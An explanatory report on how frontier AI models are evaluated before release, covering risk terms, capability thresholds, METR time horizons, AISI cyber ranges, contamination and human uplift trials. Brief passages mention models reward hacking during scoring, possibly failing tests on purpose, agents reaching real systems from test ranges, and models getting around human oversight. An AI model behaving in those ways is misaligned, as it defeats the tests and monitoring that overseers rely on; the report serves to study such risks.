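# Risk evaluation of AI systems before release: what is tested, who tests it, and how the results are reported

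## What is evaluated before an AI model is released, and by whom

Pre-release evaluation is the testing and analysis of an AI model's risks before people outside the company that built it can use it. Companies do most of this work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Testers examine what the model could help someone do, how it behaves when it has a choice, and whether its protections hold when people attack them. The company then releases the model to everyone, gives it to a few customers, changes it or holds it back.

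In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that state what a machine-learning model is for, where it fails and how well it performs. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a much longer "system card", which covered what outside experts had got the model to do and what the company had changed in response. Two months later Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test both for dangerous abilities and for a model's inclination to use them, and should use the results in decisions about training and release. In November 2023 Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the United States announced a counterpart, whose successor is the Commerce Department's testing centre CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026). Ziosi, Plueckebaum and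 colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that adoption of the cards is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, uses that field's definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI safety by Yoshua Bengio and a large panel of experts, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A model that can write working attack code is a hazard, and how big a risk it is depends on who can access it, what they want, and what they could have done without it. Business standards use "risk" more loosely. Ziosi and colleagues cite ISO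 31000, which defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad, so a late product launch also counts as a risk.

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get the best out of it, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Evidence that a model can do something doesn't show that it tends to, so the two need different tests. To measure capability, testers try as hard as they can to draw out the model's best performance, using prompts, tools, computing time and extra training. This is called elicitation. To measure propensity, they set up a situation and observe what the model does.

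A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk. It may be technical, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, or a policy, such as a rule about who gets access. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a model's performance, abilities, weaknesses or likely effects, though people often use the word interchangeably with "benchmark" and "audit". A benchmark is one evaluation tool, a fixed set of scored tasks that lets testers compare models. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system meets a standard, a policy or its own claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a frontier company needs deep access to information the company does not publish. For example, a score of 70% on a virology quiz is a benchmark result. If virologists spend a week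 trying to get a usable laboratory protocol out of the model, that is an evaluation without a benchmark. An auditor would check whether the company gave the quiz to the same model it released, and whether it then did what its own policy requires at that score.

### From a test to a decision

The decision to release a model depends on more than a test result. It is the last step in a chain that runs from a threat scenario through a test, a result, a threshold, a safeguard and an estimate of residual risk. The example of Heron, an invented model, shows how much each step depends on someone's judgement.

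Heron's makers worry about cyberattacks, so they begin with a scenario in which a small criminal gang with no expert skills uses Heron to break into a hospital's network and lock its records for ransom. The team chose this scenario over others, such as an attack by a hostile state, a bored teenager or a disgruntled employee, and that choice determines what they will measure. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this step risk modelling. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that AISI cannot turn evaluation results into assessments of risk without it, and that doing it well often takes highly sensitive information about threat actors, which a company may not have.

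The team cannot attack a real hospital, so it builds 40 practice break-ins in which the model must find a piece of text hidden on a target computer, a format known as capture the flag. Somebody then has to judge whether these tasks resemble the attack in the scenario. The scenario involves an unskilled gang, so at least some of the prompts should read as though unskilled people wrote them. The tasks also have to cover the whole attack, because the AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another, and a poor score in one area gives little assurance about the others.

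Heron solves 22 of the 40 and fails all five tasks that string several intrusions together. It might do better with different tools and prompts or more computing time, so a failure does not prove that it lacks the ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case for this sort of reason, and that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about it.

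The next step is to compare the result with a threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company set in advance. Heron's makers defined theirs in words, as the ability to carry out a complete attack on a poorly defended organisation without expert help, so a score of 22 out of 40 cannot settle whether the model meets it. AISI's long-term aim is to state beforehand which test results would cross the threshold, but it describes this as an ambition. OpenAI had the same difficulty in August 2026 with a model called Astra. After internal tests, it told the news site Axios that it "cannot rule out" a "critical" level of cyber capability, and it slowed the model's development while it tested further (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). About three weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold because, with the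 right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step.

Heron's makers decide to act as if their model had crossed the threshold. They add a filter against requests for attack code and hire a red team, people who deliberately try to make a system fail. The red team gets past the filter in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6%. A criminal could try repeatedly, however. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. If the company closes accounts after three blocked requests, the probability for one account falls to about 17%, though a gang can open more accounts. Getting past the filter also doesn't guarantee a successful attack on a hospital. Estimating the remaining risk also requires guessing how many gangs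 there are, how patient they are, how much damage they would do and whether they could get the same help elsewhere, none of which the red team's test measures.

Even a good estimate would leave open whether the risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says that its members assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and that the final answer depends on where the company will deploy the model and on the broader risk landscape. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. OpenAI is now rewriting these rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heron's makers might give the model to hospital security teams first, because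 those teams could use it to find their own weak points, but others could decide to wait based on the same evidence.

Two decisions from 2026, both of which may have been right, show that a company's risk threshold does not always determine whether it releases a model. In April, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from its Claude Mythos Preview remained low, but it withheld the model from general release, mainly because of its cyber abilities, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states explicitly that the company's safety framework did not require this restriction. OpenAI's Astra did cross a threshold, the company's Critical one, and OpenAI released it broadly on September 3 with stronger protections against harmful cyber use, as described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

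### Which risks get tested

Companies and government testers concentrate on roughly the same areas:

- Biological and chemical weapons. The worry is that a model helps someone make a known agent, or helps skilled people devise a new one. Anthropic rates the two separately. For Mythos Preview it called the first risk "very low but not negligible" and the second low, "with substantial uncertainty".
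- Cyberattack. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders want the same ability, which is why this area produces the hardest release decisions.
- Automated AI research, where models speed up the making of their successors, perhaps faster than people can check the results. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. It judged that Mythos Preview fell short, but held that conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.
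- Misaligned behaviour, in which a model uses its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. The extreme case is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises an awkward question here: is a badly specified goal a hazard in any system, or only in a superintelligent one that schemes? The answer affects how early testers should start looking.
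- Manipulation, which means changing what people believe or do without their full awareness.
- Harms to users, such as false medical information, encouragement of self-harm, or biased answers.

The last two seem to get less attention than the others, though no study appears to have measured this across companies. The AI Security Institute chooses its areas by their potential for very large harm, which favours weapons and hacking, although it also has a team on societal impacts. The Mythos Preview card has about 90 pages on alignment and about three, in an appendix, on child safety, self-harm and disordered eating. Page counts are a crude measure, and Anthropic had a reason for the difference that would not apply to a chatbot with a billion users, since only a small number of users would get this model.

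Some harms can hardly be tested for before release. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the theft of models and user data, as well as "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider class of systemic risks, which arise from the way AI changes habits, organisations and society. These risks depend on what large numbers of people do with a model over months or years, which a laboratory test of a few weeks cannot reproduce. The report also notes that products in many sectors may be built on one model, so the developer cannot easily know all the uses it would have to test.

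### The testers and their documents

Company teams run the core assessments. They know the model best and can test versions without safeguards, which outsiders often cannot access. But they also work for an organisation that wants to launch the model. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest in which safety staff are under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early.

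Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its claims about risk. They include Apollo Research and METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and reviews companies' risk assessments. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three jobs that companies give them: checking the company's own work, testing the model by independent methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. Evaluators still usually work under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that brings assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire into the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

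Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI also test models, and can draw on national security knowledge that private testers lack. AISI does not treat its results as certificates of safety, because its staff think the science is too immature for anyone to declare a system safe based on an outside evaluation.

Frontier AI has almost no auditors in the full sense of the word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

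Three kinds of document recur in AI risk evaluation. A company safety framework sets out in advance which model abilities would trigger which safeguards; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. A system card reports the tests and safeguards for a particular model. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from all of a company's models, including unreleased ones.

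### Why testing before release can come too late

All of these terms developed with the launch date as their reference point. Launch is a sensible deadline for evaluating a chatbot that only answers questions, since a model nobody can use does little harm. It is less suitable now that companies first use their strongest models internally, to write code and act on company systems. Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise even if a model never reaches an outside customer.

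Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before publishing its system card. It first held a 24-hour alignment review, which it had never done before, because it was worried about the model damaging its infrastructure. It later reported that internal use had revealed problems in its safety processes. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a similar experience that summer, when limited internal use of a long-running model exposed unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access.

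Company rules have begun to move the deadline for safety work earlier, though unevenly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and EU law in mind, covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. By November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was treating research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. It had gone further in September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, while the model is still in training.

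## Tests of what a model can do

Companies usually test a model's capabilities first, whether during training or just before launch, because a model that cannot do something dangerous needs no safeguard against it. The simplest tests are sets of questions. In others, testers give the model tools and a task to complete, or ask it to break into a practice computer network.

### How testers build and score a test

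Specialists write the questions for a question set, agree on the answers, and ideally keep both off the internet. Testers put each question to the model, often several times. A program can mark answers that are either right or wrong, while longer ones need an expert or a second model with a marking scheme. The raw score means little by itself, because guessing earns 25% on a four-option test and human experts may fall well short of 100%. A good test therefore comes with scores from people who took it under the same conditions. A model that gets 70% on a 200-question test could plausibly have a true rate from 64% to 76%, so a three-point gap between two models could easily be luck.

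Question sets are easy to run, but they mostly test what a model knows, and many of the scenarios that worry companies depend on what tasks it can complete. Testers therefore also give tasks to agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs such a test. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the result of each action. They try the model on a small practice set of tasks, choose the scaffold that suits it and fix any failures caused by the setup. They then run the model six independent times on each task in the larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in all.

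A program scores the runs, but staff also check whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work with and whether it cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review each one. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least a week or two because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

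To test hacking ability, testers increasingly use cyber ranges, which AISI describes as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems. The agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone. AISI started with the capture-the-flag puzzles that Heron's makers used in the earlier example. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI moved on because the public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. AISI's ranges combine several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software. Testers also have to isolate each range, because agents under test have occasionally reached real systems.

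### METR's time horizon

Scores from different tests can't be compared directly, because 60% on an easy test may be less impressive than 20% on a hard one. METR avoids this problem by rating each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects the model to complete in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure, and the resulting graph has spread widely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting it as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work.

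To calculate the horizon, METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. In its usual form the curve is

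P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and b is 1. The curve then predicts 80% success on one-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks.

A four-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. An agent that succeeds at a four-hour task typically finishes it several times faster than a person would. The human times come from professionals whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and an experienced employee would probably be much quicker. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and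 three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In the fitted curve, tasks that took people about 30 minutes were hardly any harder for the models than tasks that took about 2 minutes. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

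The method also needs tasks that the model fails. Without them, the upper end of the curve is poorly constrained and the estimate can be far off. In early 2026, for example, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". METR (2026) had just enlarged the set in January, from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But METR acknowledged that it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Timing long tasks is expensive, because a 40-hour task requires paying several experts for a week each, and some of them will fail. By February METR considered even the larger set nearly saturated, and since May its results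 page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's time horizons to include the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 16 hours could be 7 or 37. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. A company that compares a model with a threshold when deciding whether to release it needs the horizon itself, which is the less certain of the two estimates.

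METR published an update in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

### The Zero Energy range

AISI has had to make its cyber ranges harder at a similar pace. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the later one would still lead by at least three successes about 13% of the time. The later version also solved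 Cooling Tower, an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

AISI then built Zero Energy, its hardest range to date, and published the results on December 1, 2026. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research areas, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches for attacks on individual machines. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. The review matters because a badly designed network would make any model look dangerous. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the builders did not plant a route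 to the target, unlike in The Last Ones. The agents received a starting machine but no login details for the company's network, and their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research area.

AISI tested three OpenAI models on a cyber range. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities Critical in September. The two Astra models differed mainly in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headlines of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra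 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, presumably give the time of the fastest run. Shanklin also notes that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

Zorz lists many limits that AISI sets out in its technical report. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One built-in Windows defence was disabled because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. These limits mostly suggest that a real attack would be harder, but AISI adds that better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results.

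A mistake in the range's router also limits what the result shows. It let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outer ones, so they began from a better position than AISI had intended. AISI had not planted a route through the range, but the mistake created a shortcut, which weakens the claim that the models defeated the whole design. The result still matters because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and failed, and because real networks also contain configuration mistakes.

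Successes are much easier to interpret than failures, but even twelve successes in twelve runs leave some room for chance. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to a defender, because either rate is enough for an attacker who can pay a few hundred dollars per attempt.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

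An agent may fail because it lacks ability, but also because of a poor prompt, a missing tool, a small budget, a broken task or a refusal. Elicitation is the work of removing these other causes. METR uses a practice set for this purpose and also checks that the model had enough text to work with. Refusals are a particular problem because a model that declines to write attack code scores zero as a result of its safeguards, whatever its ability. AISI therefore tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled, and OpenAI measured Astra's cyber ability with the access it gives to vetted defenders rather than ordinary users. A model could also fail on purpose if it recognised the test, which is a question for tests of conduct.

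One clean success shows that a model has an ability, but testers can never be sure that a model lacks one, because someone may later find a prompt or tool that brings it out. After release, outsiders have months to try things that the testers had only days for. When a model fails a test, the report should therefore always describe how the testers tried to get it to succeed, including which tools the model had, how much computing it used, and whether they tried extra training.

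Even with perfect elicitation, a model that fails every attempt at a task could have a higher success rate than most people expect. If its true success rate is p, the chance of failing 20 times out of 20 is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. That is the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible after 20 failures. Heron, the invented model in the earlier example, failed all five of its multi-stage tasks. If those are treated as five equal attempts, the upper bound is 45%.

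| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

The last column uses the same calculation as the one for Heron's filter. At a success rate of 10%, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This assumes that the tries are independent and that the person can recognise a success. Recognising success is usually easy in hacking, where the person can see whether they got into the system, but an amateur following a wrong laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks that it is wrong.

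Testing properly for rare successes is expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and take about 4,600 hours. A tester would also learn little about other networks from those runs, because results can depend more on the task than on chance. On many of METR's tasks, for example, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed. Repeating one task shows how much chance affects the result on that task, but a tester who wants to know about a whole class of attacks needs many different tasks.

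The same arithmetic applies to a 99% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. METR estimated in January 2026 that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Construct validity, contamination and saturation

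A test has construct validity if it measures what its name suggests. A "hacking" test in which every target has one known vulnerability may instead measure how well a model follows clues. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) checked for this kind of gap by giving six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index. None of the models, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

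METR similarly reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than on its time-horizon tasks, which are self-contained and can be marked by a program. The November update includes tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A company worried about automated AI research would be wrong to treat a long time horizon as evidence that a model can run a research programme.

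Tests can understate a model's abilities as well as exaggerate them. Tidy tasks make a model look more useful than it would be in an ordinary office, but tests in which the agent works alone leave out the help that a skilled criminal could give it. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, which would require a trial with people.

Contamination means that a model has seen the test, or something very close to it, during training. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Known flaws come with public write-ups, so Astra could have learned some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according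 to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze.

The 61-point difference could reflect harder flaws in the newer set as well as contamination. A fair comparison would need a model that had seen neither set. The rebuilt test still separated Astra clearly from GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a test on which one model already has a perfect score cannot show that another is stronger. During the rebuilt test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Its percentage score understates what it did, because the benchmark was meant to measure skill with known flaws.

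Contamination is in one respect less of a problem for safety than for product comparisons, because it makes a model look more capable than it is, and a company that believes the score will err on the side of caution. It becomes dangerous when a company dismisses an alarming score as contamination without building a clean test. Keeping tests secret helps prevent contamination, and the US government has even classified a cyber benchmark.

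A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. A saturated test still shows that a model can do at least this much, but not how much more it can do or whether the next model is better. On the Zero Energy range, OpenAI's models went from no successes to succeeding on every attempt within one generation, so AISI needs another range to measure further progress.

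Some parts of a test saturate before others. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's hacking ability, Astra averaged 100% on two groups of single tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. On a third group, about evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own assessment, in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, and with the later success on Zero Energy, but the targets differed in each case and "hardened" has no agreed meaning.

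### When a company cannot rule a capability out

For several years companies could use easy tests to argue that a model was safe. A model that failed a basic virology quiz or an introductory hacking puzzle was so far below the threshold for dangerous capabilities that nobody needed a precise estimate. That argument stops working once models pass the easy tests, and the company then has to make a harder test, run a trial with people, or concede that it doesn't know. In May 2025 Anthropic conceded that it didn't know whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It switched on stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

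OpenAI's statement about Astra on August 7, 2026 follows the same logic. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had only expert views and preliminary results from the previous few days. This evidence could not establish that Astra met either condition, but it was strong enough that OpenAI could not rule that out.

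OpenAI took precautions before it knew whether Astra met the threshold. It moved Astra into isolated test environments with restricted network access, better protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. Monitors began to read the model's written reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including in training, and could trigger a review that interrupts dangerous activity. OpenAI also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Over the next 25 days it collected the evidence described above, and on September 1 it concluded from that evidence that Astra met the threshold.

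The phrase "cannot rule out" did distinguish between models here, since OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol with similar methods and placed it one level lower, at High. But the phrase may still be too easy to satisfy. No finite set of failures excludes a capability completely, so a company could apply the phrase to almost any model, and a threshold that every model might have crossed is of little use. A rule written before the tests would help if it stated how much evidence is enough to exclude a capability, such as a 95% bound below 1% on tasks that outside experts accept as realistic, after a stated amount of elicitation. Neither of OpenAI's two conditions contains such a number, and a word such as "many" leaves the judgement to the people who run the tests.

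At launch, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and to extend access to more defenders later. It expected the checks it added as a precaution to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and sometimes to slow or stop legitimate work, including efforts to fix the flaws that such a model can find.

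## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Good laboratory advice from a model is dangerous only if someone can follow it, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure whether they can. They may misread the advice, fail to notice a mistake or lack the practical skill to carry it out.

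These trials became more important once models started to beat experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to an essay by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial so far (METR, 2026).

### How an uplift trial works

These trials use a design from medicine, in which researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to a group that can use the model or a control group that can't. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might also be more skilled or more motivated. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. The control group has ordinary internet access, because an attacker already has search engines, textbooks and videos, and the trial should measure only the help that the model adds to these. Graders then score the work without knowing which group produced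 it, so their opinions about AI can't affect the marks.

Researchers report the result as a difference or a ratio. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the model group succeed, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. A rise from 1% to 2% has the same ratio but a difference of only 1 percentage point, so a ratio means little without the control group's rate.

The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its models with the tools people had in 2023. A fixed baseline stops each new model from looking harmless just because the last one was almost as helpful. But it doesn't show how much a new release would add to what people can already get from other models.

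### Trials with written plans

In most published trials, participants write a plan rather than do laboratory work. To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported the Opus 4 result as an uplift of 2.53 times over the control group. All participants still made critical errors.

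Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. With a control score of 25%, however, even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high, so this trial could not have reached the upper threshold. The result was just below the lower threshold, which Opus 4 would have crossed if its users had averaged just over 70% or if the control group had averaged 22%. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way on both averages, so it was right to treat the result as too close to the threshold to rule out the danger.

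The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies and listed only Anthropic as having reported such a trial.

By April 2026 Anthropic was recruiting biologists with PhDs for these trials. In its trial of Claude Mythos Preview, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six.

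In an earlier trial, protocols written with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, so the older model appeared to help more than its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain the difference, but with groups of ten it could easily be chance. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols without a biologist, and these averaged 4.0 failures, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could write on its own.

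Some exercises that companies describe as uplift trials have no control group. Anthropic asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview, and since all ten had the model, graders could compare the plans only with those from earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked each pair to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and two of the pairs without a specialist did better than all three that had one. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

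Anthropic called this its strongest single sign that the model might be nearing the higher of its two biological thresholds. But every pair had the model, so the 72.5 days is the graders' guess, and nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without AI. If both kinds of pair were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of work apart.

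*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger written trial, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It was randomised, with three experimental groups. In total, 527 teams played the attacker, and 67 experts graded the results. The measured uplift was below the study's threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Biology raised the least concern. Companies have concentrated on biology, so the result is a reason to test the other areas as carefully.

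### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a real laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no instructions and no help from staff.

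The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone took a four-hour course on using such models before being assigned to a group, so that training would not differ between the groups. The researchers blocked the control group's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and shuffled the two groups' samples together before staff tested them.

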